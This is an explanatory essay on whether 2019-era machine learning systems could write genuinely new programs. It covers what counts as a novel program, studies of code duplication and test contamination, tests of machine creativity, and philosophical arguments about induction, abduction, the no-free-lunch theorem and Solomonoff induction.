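# Whether machine learning systems of 2019 could write new programs, and whether they were narrow rather than general

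## The claim made in 2019 and the argument behind it

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. By 2019 it had produced usable speech recognition and translation, and a program that beat a champion at the board game Go. But several writers at the time held that such systems could not write a computer program that was not among their examples. They took this as a sign that the systems were narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a fixed range of tasks, rather than general AI (AGI), which would have the breadth or adaptability of human intelligence.

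In September 2019, Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, granted in *Pursuit of the AI Singularity Is Modern Alchemy*, published by Mind Matters, that software can write other software, "but not creatively". His example was the source code behind a page of Google search results. A program writes that code, and Marks credited any creativity in it to the people who wrote the program.

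François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, had made the point more concretely in the 2017 Keras Blog post *The limitations of deep learning*. He argued that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the codebase, even with millions of descriptions, each paired with the source code that engineers wrote to meet it.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argued from the theory of knowledge that people learn by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Bayesian updating revises the odds of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, but he argued that it "cannot generate novel guesses" about the purpose of another person's action. He also argued that no AI of the time could imitate complex new behaviour as our pre-human ancestors did.

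### Learning to sort and learning to write a sorting program

Suppose engineers want a system that sorts lists of numbers. They collect many thousands of pairs, each containing a jumbled list and the same list in order. One pair matches (3, 1, 2) with (1, 2, 3), and another matches (9, 4) with (4, 9). These pairs are the training set.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using a simple formula that depends on its weights. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless, such as 7, 0, 2. Training means repeatedly measuring the error, or the distance between the output and the right answer, and changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In symbols,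 a weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. After enough rounds, the network's outputs come close to the answers in the training set.

That alone does not show that the network can sort, since it may just have stored the pairs. So the engineers test it on a held-out problem, one they deliberately kept out of the training set, such as 8, 5, 6. A right answer is some evidence that the network has learned a rule that covers more than the lists it trained on. But it is no evidence if 8, 5, 6 accidentally got into the training set. This fault is called contamination, and it is a real worry with systems that learn from large parts of the internet.

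On the Keras Blog, Chollet called learning a sorting algorithm "tremendously difficult" for a network of this kind. Even a network that could sort any list of any length would not have written a sorting program, which is text that a person could read, check and run on another machine.

A language model can produce such a text. It is also a neural network, but it is trained on a large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. If the training set includes computer code and the text so far is the opening line of a function named "sort_numbers", the model will give a high probability to tokens that commonly follow such a line and a very low probability to unrelated tokens such as "banana". The system picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again until the function is complete. The probability of the whole function is the product of each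 token's probability given the tokens before it.

Program synthesis, the older and wider field, is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification of what it must do. The specification might be a formula, a description in English, or just the two pairs above. Given the pairs, a synthesiser can try combinations of ready-made operations (reverse the list, swap two neighbours if they are out of order, repeat) until one gives the right answer on both, and then return that combination as its program. It may use a neural network to decide which combinations to try first, or it may use no learning at all.

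For a system that writes programs, a held-out problem is an unfamiliar task rather than an unfamiliar list. Asking for a function that returns the second-largest number tests such a system only if its examples included no function of that sort.

### The argument set out

None of the three writers set the whole argument down in order. Put together from what they wrote, it runs like this, where "these systems" are the learning systems published from about 2015 until mid-2020, when the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors:

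1. These systems learn by induction from examples: they infer from observed cases to unobserved ones.
2. Induction yields only what the examples contain.
3. A new program, one absent from the training set, needs something that the examples do not contain.
4. So these systems cannot write new programs.
5. A general intelligence can write new programs.
6. So these systems are narrow, and more of the same method will not make them general.

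The writers rely on different parts of the argument. Marks relies mostly on (2) to (4). He gives the example of an AI trained on Bach, which produces music that mimics Bach, and says the same applies to code. But (1) matters little to him, because his claim covers every computer program, learned or hand-written. He argues that a program can write a better program only if the programmer tells it how. Chollet asserts (4) and the second half of (6), but his reason concerns the smooth geometric mappings that networks compute and is narrower than a general distrust of induction. Deutsch supplies (2), (5) and (6), though he writes about thought in general and doesn't mention systems that write code. He has no doubt that an AGI is possible, but he denies that engineers can build one by adding one predetermined function after another.

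Premise (5) was also common in popular writing. In *The Case Against a General AI in 2019* (Porchlight Books, December 2018), Byron Reese described an AGI as "creative" and able to "teach itself any new skill". He described a narrow AI as a program that does one simple thing, such as playing chess or spotting spam. If an AGI can learn any skill, it can learn to program, so (5) follows almost by definition.

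Much of the dispute depends on what "contain" means. (4) follows from (1), (2) and (3) only if the word keeps one meaning throughout, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. If the examples contain only the cases literally present in them, then (2) is false of any network that correctly sorts a held-out list, because the answer 5, 6, 8 was not in its training set. If they also contain whatever a learner could infer from them, (2) is far more plausible, but (3) then needs a separate argument that a program nobody has yet written lies beyond what one could infer from a million existing programs.

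Together, (4) and (5) show that these systems fall short of general intelligence. But if (4) is false, it does not follow that they are general, because a system could write new programs and be unable to do anything else. Refuting (4) would remove only this argument for calling the systems narrow.

### Existing systems and the method

The conclusion in (6) combines two claims that need to be assessed separately. The first is that no system published by mid-2020 could write a new program. A single counterexample from those years would refute this claim, and later systems are not evidence for or against it. The second is that no system that learns from examples in this way, however large, will ever be able to write a new program. Later systems are evidence here if they use the same method, but whether they do is debatable.

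If the claim about the method is true, so is the claim about the systems of 2019, since they used the method. But the claim about the systems does not imply the claim about the method. Someone could find nothing new in any of the programs that neural networks wrote in 2019 and still expect a network a thousand times larger to do better.

All three writers moved between the two without much warning. Chollet began with what was out of reach for "current deep learning techniques". A few sentences later he dropped the word "current" and wrote that programming would stay out of reach for deep learning models "no matter how much data you throw at ...". He then explicitly ruled out scale as a solution, writing that more layers and more training data could only "superficially palliate some of these issues". This was a bold claim about deep learning as a method, but not about machines in general.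 Chollet thought that computer programs were a likely medium for machine reasoning, and he wanted researchers to find ways of learning them that went beyond mapping inputs to outputs.

Marks observed that attempts to create AI that writes better AI had so far failed, and then claimed without qualification that computer code cannot be creative. If he is right, no change of method could help. Deutsch commented on the AI of the day in his essay, but he also made a much stronger claim about technique. He argued that to build an AGI, programmers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Nearly all machine learning works that way, so a bigger version of the existing systems would not have met his requirement.

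### What researchers expected at the time

These were the views of individuals, and two kinds of evidence show how far others shared them. The first is a catalogue of sceptical arguments. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* on 12 August 2019 and updated it that October. In it, Robert Long and Asya Bergal gathered published arguments that known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", would fall short of human-level performance. They started from well-known criticisms, searched outward from there and asked colleagues for more. They took no position on which arguments were sound, and they included works whose authors had never drawn the pessimistic conclusion.

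The list does not include programming. Three of its arguments are based on how the methods work: that intelligence needs innate knowledge which engineers cannot currently build in, that training would take more data than anyone could gather, and that the world holds a vast number of improbable situations which may never appear in training. The list also includes six capacities that critics thought necessary and hard to engineer: causal models, compositionality (building new meanings out of known parts), learning abstract rules, handling hierarchical structure, transferring lessons from one task to another, and common sense. The remaining entries are arguments from history, such as the failure of earlier predictions and the slow progress on robot hands and open-ended question answering.

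The omission of programming from the list suggests that inability to write new programs was not a standard objection in 2019, but it does not show that nobody doubted machines could program. Chollet clearly did, and the list does not cite his post. The list also deals mostly with underlying capacities and hardly at all with particular jobs. A critic who thought networks incapable of abstract rules or composition would presumably have expected them to program badly, since code consists almost entirely of these. The argument from capacities has the same form as (4) to (6): general intelligence requires some ability, current methods cannot supply it, so current methods will not produce general intelligence. AI Impacts pointed out in a note that one could resist this argument by denying either that the ability is required or that current methods cannot supply it.

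Forecasts are the other kind of evidence. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Between May and June 2016, 352 researchers replied, 21% of those contacted. Respondents estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible. One milestone was a system that could write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method of sorting. The system had to write "code that sorts a list, rather than just being able to sort lists". It would be given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort sorting lists.

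The median forecast, based on 36 answers, was 8.2 years, which points to the second half of 2024. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each set of points and averaged the curves, and the median is the time at which the average reached 50%. For comparison, the respondents' forecast was 6.2 years for a network that could learn to sort lists of much bigger numbers than any in its training set, and 43.4 years for research-level mathematics. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was a 50% chance within 45 years.

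Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the same question to a new sample of conference authors in autumn 2019, and some replied in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the full results of both rounds. In 2019 they asked when the milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is a stricter test than feasibility. In each round, some respondents estimated the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability, and others estimated its probability by a given year.

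| Survey | Answers | What respondents gave | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 3, 10 and 20 years |
| 2016 | 19 | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | 50%, 79% and 90% |
| 2019 | 11 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 10 and 15 years |
| 2019 | 23 | Chance within 1, 5 and 10 years | 8%, 40% and 70% |

The samples are tiny and individual answers vary widely. In 2019, estimates of the time until a 50% chance of success ranged from two years to a hundred, and estimates of the chance of success within five years ranged from 1% to 100%. But the medians are informative. The median of 8% for the coming year suggests that few respondents thought success was imminent, which fits (4) if it is read as a claim about the systems of the day. The median of 70% within ten years does not fit a belief that machines could never succeed.

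It is less clear whether this counts against the claim about the method, because the question did not specify a method, and even a program synthesiser that had learned nothing from examples would have qualified. A respondent who agreed with Chollet about deep learning could still have answered 70% because they expected some other technique to succeed first.

The survey also bears on (5). Grace and colleagues described their 32 milestones as "narrow", and respondents expected machines to write simple Python code more than 35 years before they could do everything. Neither group seems to have regarded writing a short program as a sign of general intelligence. Admittedly, the survey's example, quicksort, was easy. Tony Hoare published the algorithm in 1961, and code for it appears in many textbooks and public repositories, so a language model could pass this test by reproducing a program that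 appeared often in its training data.

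## What makes a program new

A language model that reproduces quicksort from its training set has written nothing new. Other cases are harder to judge, because a program can be new in its text, in its function or in its algorithm.

A program's text is new if its sequence of tokens does not occur in the training set. Its function is new if no program in the training set returns the same output as it does for every possible input. "Function" here has its mathematical sense of a rule that assigns an output to every input. Its algorithm is new if the program works by a method that nobody has used before.

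Two different algorithms can compute the same function. Quicksort and insertion sort, for example, give the same output for every list, such as 1, 2, 3 for the list 3, 1, 2. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then does the same to each part. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already handled.

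A computer can quickly check whether two programs have the same text, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs have the same function. Testers therefore run both on many inputs and treat matching outputs as strong evidence that they do. Judging whether an algorithm is new requires knowledge of the literature, and experts can disagree about how much a method must differ from earlier ones.

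In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history, meaning that nobody had them before. A student who works out quicksort on her own, decades after Hoare, has an idea that is new to her but not to history. For a learning system, the closest thing to prior knowledge is the training set. Premise (3) concerns programs absent from the training set, so it is about what is new to the system. If a system produced quicksort from a training set with no trace of it, (4) would be false, even though computer scientists already know quicksort.

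### Four hard cases

| Case | New text? | New function? | New algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with the variables renamed | Only on an exact comparison | No | No |
| A known algorithm in another language | Yes | No | No |
| Two familiar routines joined | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| A random string that happens to compile | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |

If a student copies a classmate's program and only renames the variable "total" to "sum", the text would count as new in an exact comparison, even though the student has done no programming. This is a reason to ignore names when comparing programs.

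Translating a program into another language takes more skill. Suppose the training set includes binary search, a fast way to find an item in a sorted list, written in Python but never in Rust. To write it in Rust, a system has to apply both the method and the rules of Rust. The text is new, but the program returns the same results as the Python version.

Combining routines can produce a program with a new function. If one routine removes repeated items from a list and another sorts it, a program that uses both does something neither does alone. This usually involves no new idea, but sometimes the combination is itself a new idea. In 1997 David Musser published introsort, which starts as quicksort and switches to another existing method, heapsort, when quicksort is performing badly. Programmers count introsort as a new algorithm even though it has the same function as earlier sorting algorithms.

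The random string's text is almost certainly new, and it may do something that no program in the training data does, such as adding 17 to every third number in a list, but nobody wanted that done. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports that Boden required creative products to be valuable and surprising as well as novel, and adds that it is unclear how to measure these qualities. For programs, one kind of value is fairly easy to measure, namely whether the program meets a specification that somebody set. So the useful question is whether a system can write new programs that meet a given specification.

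### A counting example

A toy language might have 30 built-in functions, such as "sort", "reverse" and "double every number". A program is a chain of five of them, each working on the output of the one before. There are 30 choices at each step, so the language has 30⁵ = 24,300,000 programs. Engineers could train a system on 100,000 of these, about 0.4%. They could then pick programs at random from the whole language, run each one on a few inputs, and show the system only the inputs and outputs. The system would have to find a program that turns those inputs into those outputs.

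A system that had only memorised its training set would have seen the target program in about four of every thousand problems. If a system solves 600 in a thousand, it has almost certainly written hundreds of programs that were not in its training set.

The "almost" is needed because many chains compute the same function. Doubling every number and then reversing the list gives the same result as reversing first and then doubling, so one memorised program can solve several problems whose target programs were not in the training set. If every function had ten programs, the language would have 2.43 million functions, and the training set would cover at most 100,000 of them, or 4.1%. Memorisation would still fall far short of explaining a score of 60%. In practice some functions have many more programs than others, so a careful tester would also remove every test problem that a training program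 already solves.

A high score after that would prove that the system can produce new text and new functions, but not that it can produce new algorithms. The designers supplied all 30 functions and the rule for chaining them, and an ordinary computer could list all 24.3 million chains without learning anything. One of those chains might be a clever method that nobody had thought of, but the score would not be evidence of that. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether any real system could reach such a score.

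### How much human code is new

Human programmers also reuse what they have seen. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) asked how much of a new project an engineer could complete if she could only copy and paste from all the code ever written. To approximate all that code, they collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, totaling 420 million lines.

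The researchers counted a token in a project as redundant if it was part of a run of a given length that also appeared elsewhere in the collection. The runs ranged from 6 tokens, about one line, to 120, roughly 17 lines. To exclude trivial matches, they ignored duplicate files, files with the same name and the standard opening lines that load libraries. They also repeated the count after replacing programmers' chosen names with neutral labels, so that renamed copies would match. For most projects, they estimated the result from a sample of about 1,500 tokens, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

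The table shows what share of the median project is redundant. The first figure in each cell is for exact matches, and the second is for matches after renaming.

| Length of run | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 63.3% / 98.3% | 54.5% / 97.9% | 69.5% / 98.2% |
| 20 tokens | 7.8% / 59.5% | 3.2% / 48.1% | 9.6% / 72.2% |
| 35 tokens | 4.1% / 14.8% | 0.9% / 9.8% | 3.9% / 23.0% |
| 77 tokens | 2.0% / 4.5% | 0.1% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 4.9% |
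| 120 tokens | 1.4% / 2.7% | 0.0% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 2.6% |

Apart from its names, almost every line a programmer writes has appeared before, but almost no 17-line passage has. Gabel and Su thought the few long matches were mostly deliberate copies. A bigger collection would probably not have changed these results much. When they compared one Java game with larger and larger samples of the collection, its redundancy at 20 tokens rose quickly, then levelled off before they had used half the files.

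If a critic in 2019 dismissed a machine's program because each of its lines already existed somewhere, the same standard would dismiss nearly all human code. But the study compared only text, so a 17-line passage with no match anywhere may still do a common task in the usual way.

Whole files, however, are often copied. Lopes and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, looked for copied files on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They excluded forks, which GitHub labels as copies of other projects. The remaining 4.5 million projects, in four programming languages, contained 428 million files, but only 85 million of them (about a fifth) were distinct (reprinted in Máj, 2023, *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*).

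The duplication rate was 94% in JavaScript, 73% in C++, 71% in Python and 40% in Java. JavaScript dominates the total, with 262 million files, according to Lopes in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*. Much of its duplication comes from npm, a tool that installs ready-made libraries, because many developers upload the installed libraries along with their own work, which is closer to storing code than writing it. Popular projects had duplicates too. Máj notes that among the thousand most popular projects in each language, the rate was still 44% in JavaScript, 41% in C++, 28% in Python and 9% in Java.

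These results are compatible with Gabel and Su's, because Gabel and Su excluded copied files. Programmers freely copy whole files, but when they write more than a few lines themselves, the text is nearly always new.

### How duplicates inflate test scores

Researchers often split a collection of code at random into a training set and a test set. If a file has a near-copy, one version may end up in the training set and the other in the test set. The model is then tested on a file that looks new but is nearly the same as one it was trained on.

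Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, examined ten collections of code that other researchers had used. Their creators had already removed exact copies, but near-copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of the files, depending on the collection. He inspected 200 of the pairs his software had matched, and all were real duplicates.

Next he trained models on collections with the duplicates left in, as earlier researchers had done, and compared their scores on two test sets, one with near-copies of training files and one without. On JavaScript code, a simple neural language model guessed the next token correctly 55.1% of the time with the near-copies and 49.1% without them. When the next token was a name chosen by a programmer, its accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. The score of JsNice, which suggests variable names without using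 a neural network, fell from 55.0% to 34.4%. Larger versions of the language model gained more from duplicates, presumably because they had more room to memorise them.

So duplicates accounted for about half of the small model's apparent skill with names, but most of its overall accuracy remained after they were removed. None of these models wrote whole programs, so neither result concerns that ability, but both are a good reason to distrust any score from 2019 that was reported without a check for near-copies.

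### Ways to test for novelty

The simplest check is to search the training set for an exact match to the text the system produced. This is fast, but it misses a copy that differs by even a single variable name.

In clone detection, software engineers distinguish copies that differ only in layout and comments, copies with new names, copies with a few statements added or removed, and programs that do the same job with different code. Allamanis compared the names and fixed values in two files. He counted the files as duplicates if they shared at least 80% of the distinct items found in either file, and at least 70% when repeated items were counted separately. This works well on careless copying but would miss a copy with every name changed. A tester generally has to run programs to detect that they do the same job with different code.

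A tester can also measure the longest passage that the output shares with any training file, which gives a length instead of a yes or no. Gabel and Su's figures help to interpret that length. A shared run of 6 tokens means very little, but one of 120 is probably a copy. Researchers later measured copying by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in a similar way.

All of these checks require access to the training set, which companies often keep private. Without it, testers can write new problems and keep them off the internet, though a new problem may have a well-known solution. They can also use problems published after the engineers collected the training data. Allamanis recommends splitting code by date where possible, but warns that developers paste old code into new files.

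These methods can show that a program was absent from the training set, but an expert still has to judge whether its algorithm was new to everyone.

### Lady Lovelace's objection and the tests of creativity

Some critics did not consider new text and new functions enough. Their objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the passage Riedl quotes, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could do "*whatever we know how to order it* to perform".

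Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered two forms of the objection. He replied to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that people cannot be certain of their own originality either, since work they think is original may have grown out of what they were taught or come from following well-known principles. He replied to the claim that a machine can never surprise us by saying that machines often surprised him, because he did not work out carefully enough what they would do. He thought philosophers wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

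The reply about teaching is strong against anyone who thinks a new program must owe nothing to earlier ones, because no program written by a person would meet that standard. The reply about surprise is weaker, because how much a result surprises someone depends on what they already knew. If surprise were the test, a calculator would seem more original to a poor mathematician than to a good one.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed a more demanding test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They complained that Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, rewards programmers for building tricks. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it produces something and its designer cannot explain how. According to Riedl, the machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults, and anyone else with the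 designer's knowledge and resources must also be unable to explain it.

Whether any program could pass the test depends on what counts as an explanation. The engineers behind a neural network could in principle write out every multiplication that led to an output. If that counts, no program will ever pass. Riedl reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable because anyone able to build a machine could eventually explain it, even a machine that learns, by deducing what data it must have had. But if a person must be able to follow the explanation, nearly every large network passes, including one that only tells cats from dogs.

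In the podcast transcript *Thinking Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2020), Bringsjord expected defenders of neural networks to claim a pass on these grounds. He answered that developers may not know how a network keeps a car in its lane, but they do know the function it approximates, which is simple. He wanted a task for which nobody has an algorithm. A good novel would impress him, once he had checked that the machine had no stored passages to draw on. On this view, a program that sorts or searches could never count, however the machine wrote it.

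The test does not fit people well either, because they have no designer. If a teacher counts as the designer, every pupil passes, because no teacher can explain how a pupil's brain produced even a dull sentence.

Riedl proposed a replacement that people can pass. An evaluator names a type of work, such as a story, and a set of constraints on it, and a referee confirms that the request is realistic for an average person. The evaluator keeps adding constraints until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across several evaluators. The rules allow a machine to pass even if people understand how it works, though Riedl thought no story generator of the time could. Testing a system on held-out programming problems is quite similar, with the specification in place of the constraints.

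Marks set a different standard in his 2019 essay for Mind Matters. A program is creative, he wrote, when it "does something it was not programmed to do". His Bach-trained AI would meet this standard if its music resembled Wagner's or Stravinsky's. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion, made a famous unexpected move, but the move did not meet the standard because AlphaGo's makers had trained it to play Go. Marks did not accept surprise as evidence of creativity, since a Google search may surprise us with the fact that a group of ferrets is called a business without being creative.

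The phrase "programmed to do" could mean three things. If it covers every step that the code and the weights determine, no program can do anything else, and Marks's standard excludes machines by definition. If it covers only what the programmers foresaw, an ordinary bug would count as creative, which Marks clearly did not intend. In the 2020 conversation, he suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming, which points to a third meaning, the task that the makers had in mind. A machine could conceivably meet that standard, but it tests whether skill carries over from one task to another, so a system built to write programs could never meet it by writing one, however original the program was.

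Bringsjord was not fully persuaded by the checkers example. He called the feat problem-solving because the two games have the same formal structure. He ranked it below using an object for a purpose its makers never imagined, and further below what he called "genuine origination".

If the brain obeys physical laws, and if genes and upbringing count as programming, then a person cannot do anything they were not programmed to do. Marks would presumably reject this comparison between people and machines, since he cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human understanding is not a computation. But then his standard depends on a theory of the mind, and nobody could tell from a program's output whether the machine that wrote it had met the standard.

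Some people have invented new algorithms, and researchers have since credited some machines with doing so too. But few people ever do, and most working programmers spend their careers applying methods that others invented. If "new program" means a new algorithm throughout the argument, premise (5) makes general intelligence depend on an ability that most people have never shown. If it means new text or a new function, any competent programmer can write one, and so could a system that scored well in the toy language.

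## Whether learning from examples can produce anything new

To score well in the toy language, a system would have to learn from its 100,000 example programs how to produce programs that were not among them. Premises (1) and (2), that learning systems work by induction and that induction yields only what the examples contain, together imply that this is impossible. The critics of machine learning drew on a philosophical argument about induction that began long before there were computers.

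### The case against induction

Someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white is reasoning by induction. In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this. The conclusion doesn't follow by logic, since the next swan could be black. The past success of induction doesn't justify it either, because that is an argument from experience. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2024) quotes Hume's objection that no such argument can prove that the future will resemble the past, because all of them are "founded on the supposition of that resemblance".

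Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher on whom Deutsch relies, recast this circular argument as a regress. A principle that justified induction would be a general claim about the world, so we would have to establish it by induction, which would need a second principle, and so on. Popper gave up induction, while other philosophers who accepted Hume's argument tried to keep it. On his account, scientists guess at a theory, derive predictions from it and try to refute it. He held that a failed prediction can refute a theory, but that no number of successful predictions can prove it or even make it probable. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured it at the eclipse of 1919.

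Deutsch applied this to machines in a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He quoted Popper's remark that people learn by "the method of trial and the elimination of error". In the full version, he recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. He argued that if he had learned by induction, he should have expected years always to begin with 19, yet he was not surprised when they began with 20.

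The point about Bayesian updating, which Deutsch made in 2019, is easy to check from the formula. If h is a hypothesis and e is new evidence, the updated probability of h is

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

If P(h) is zero at the start, it stays zero whatever the evidence, and a hypothesis missing from the list never gets a probability. So Deutsch was right that updating alone cannot generate a new guess. But the formula does not determine which hypotheses are on the initial list.

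In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Erik Larson called the missing step abduction, a term he took from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He meant forming a hypothesis to explain an observation. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article about the book, gives the example of someone who finds the street wet on a sunny day. The pavement is dry, so it has not rained. A tanker is parked down the road, so it has probably washed the street. In the same article, Larson said that in machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak", which is almost exactly (2). He added that people routinely make inferences that are not in any data.

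Larson's best example is Copernicus. In passages that Tech Monitor quotes, Larson argues that Copernicus could put the sun at the centre only by ignoring or reinterpreting centuries of observations that astronomers had fitted to an earth-centred model. More data would not have helped Copernicus, because that model was wrong.

A review for the Independent Institute reduces the book to a short argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, so computers do not have human-level intelligence. This argument covers only existing systems. To extend it to learning from examples in general, Larson needs the further claim he made to TechTalks, that deduction, induction and abduction are formally distinct, so no combination of the first two can produce the third. It is doubtful that this follows. Every step a computer takes in training a network is arithmetic,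 which is deductive, yet Larson counts the result as induction. If deductive steps can add up to induction, the formal difference alone does not show that they cannot add up to abduction.

David Miller (2018), a philosopher who defends Popper, points out in *Machine Guessing* that writers use "abduction" both for inventing a hypothesis and for choosing among hypotheses that somebody has already formulated. The wet street example is mainly about choosing, because rain and street-cleaning are both familiar causes, and a Bayesian program with both on its list could settle on the tanker. Copernicus is an example of inventing. Peirce, whom Miller quotes, called abduction the only logical operation "which introduces any new idea", but he also thought that nobody could give a reason for it and that it needed none, since it "merely offers suggestions". By that description, a program that printed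 hypotheses at random would be performing abduction, though very badly. Larson thinks machines lack a source of suggestions that are much better than random.

### How a learner chooses a rule

Suppose the engineers in the sorting example give a very simple learner only two of their pairs, those for the lists 9, 4 and 3, 1, 2. Its designers have limited it in advance to five candidate rules. The table shows what each rule does to the two training lists and to two new ones.

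| Candidate rule | 9, 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 8, 5, 6 | 5, 8, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list | 4, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 8 | 5, 6, 8 |
| Move the first item to the end | 4, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 5 |
| Reverse the list | 4, 9 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 5, 8 | 6, 8, 5 |
| Swap the first two items | 4, 9 | 1, 3, 2 | 5, 8, 6 | 8, 5, 6 |
| Leave the list alone | 9, 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 8, 5, 6 | 5, 8, 6 |

The first training pair rules out leaving the list alone, and the second rules out reversing and swapping. Sorting fits both pairs, and so does moving the first item. Both rules also give the right answer for 8, 5, 6, the engineers' held-out test list, so a learner that had settled on the wrong rule would have passed. The two rules give different answers for 5, 8, 6, and nothing in the data supports one answer over the other.

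The choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in assumptions about which rules to prefer. Suppose the designers gave sorting a starting weight of 30% and moving the first item 10%. Both rules predict the training answers perfectly, so Bayes's formula keeps their ratio at three to one. Once the other rules are eliminated, sorting has 75% and moving the first item 25%, and the learner answers 5, 6, 8. If the designers had swapped the two weights, the same data would have led it to answer 8, 6, 5. When the training answers might contain mistakes, a mismatch lowers a rule's weight without eliminating it, but the bias still decides between rules that fit equally well.

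A neural network has a much larger space of candidate rules, because every setting of its weights is one. Many settings fit the training set, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting point, the step size and the layout of the network. So the network has an inductive bias too, but nobody wrote it down, and researchers have to find out what it is by experiment.

All this supports one part of the critics' case, that examples alone never determine a rule. Miller argues that there are any number of ways to generalise from a set of experiences, so "induction" is a label for many unrelated acts rather than one procedure. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that formal systems for confirming hypotheses always depend on choices about representation and method.

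But that is a reason to reject (2), because the learner's answer for 5, 8, 6 did not follow from its examples. An inference that yields only what its premises contain is a deduction, and Miller credits John Stuart Mill with the argument that a syllogism's conclusion merely repeats its premises. Hume made the opposite complaint about induction, that its conclusions go beyond the evidence and nothing guarantees them. So a critic cannot use Hume to support (2), because he gives us reason to distrust what a learner produces but no reason to think that it produces nothing new.

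A defender of (2) could fall back on the looser reading of "contain", on which the examples and the bias together contain every rule the learner could reach. Premise (3) would then be true only if useful new programs were beyond the learner's reach, and that depends entirely on which space of rules the designers chose.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem means

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem that people often cite as a limit on machine learning. He proved that if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, on average no learner does better than any other on cases outside the training set.

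Suppose, for example, that there are eight possible inputs, the right answer to each is yes or no, and the training set gives the answers to five. The other three answers can be filled in 2³ = 8 ways, all of which fit the data. For any unseen input, four of these ways have yes and four have no. Whatever the learner predicts, averaged over the eight ways, it will be right on 1.5 of the three unseen inputs, the same as if it tossed a coin.

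No learner can therefore succeed without an inductive bias, but this does not mean learning fails on the problems people care about, because those are not a random sample of all possible rules. For example, 20 yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of answers, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 rules that assign a yes or no to every combination. Fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,000 programs are shorter than a million bits, so fewer than one rule in 2 to the power 48,576 has a program that short. Nearly all the other rules have no pattern, and a program for one of them has to more or less list every answer.

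Nobody asks a programmer for a patternless table. A learner that prefers rules with short programs does worse on these tables and better on the rules that somebody might want. This is consistent with the theorem, which only requires the gains and losses to cancel out over all rules.

The theorem applies to any way of predicting, including a person's. If it meant that machines cannot produce anything new from examples, it would mean the same for human programmers.

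### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method of induction whose candidates include every rule a computer could follow. This method is the most serious counterexample to (2).

The method needs a universal programming language, which is one that can express any program that any computer can run. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, written so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Before seeing any data, the method gives each program p a weight of

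2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a program of 11 bits gets half that. Because no program is the beginning of another, all the weights together come to no more than 1.

Suppose the data so far are a string of symbols, x. The method discards every program whose output does not begin with x and adds up the weights of the rest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

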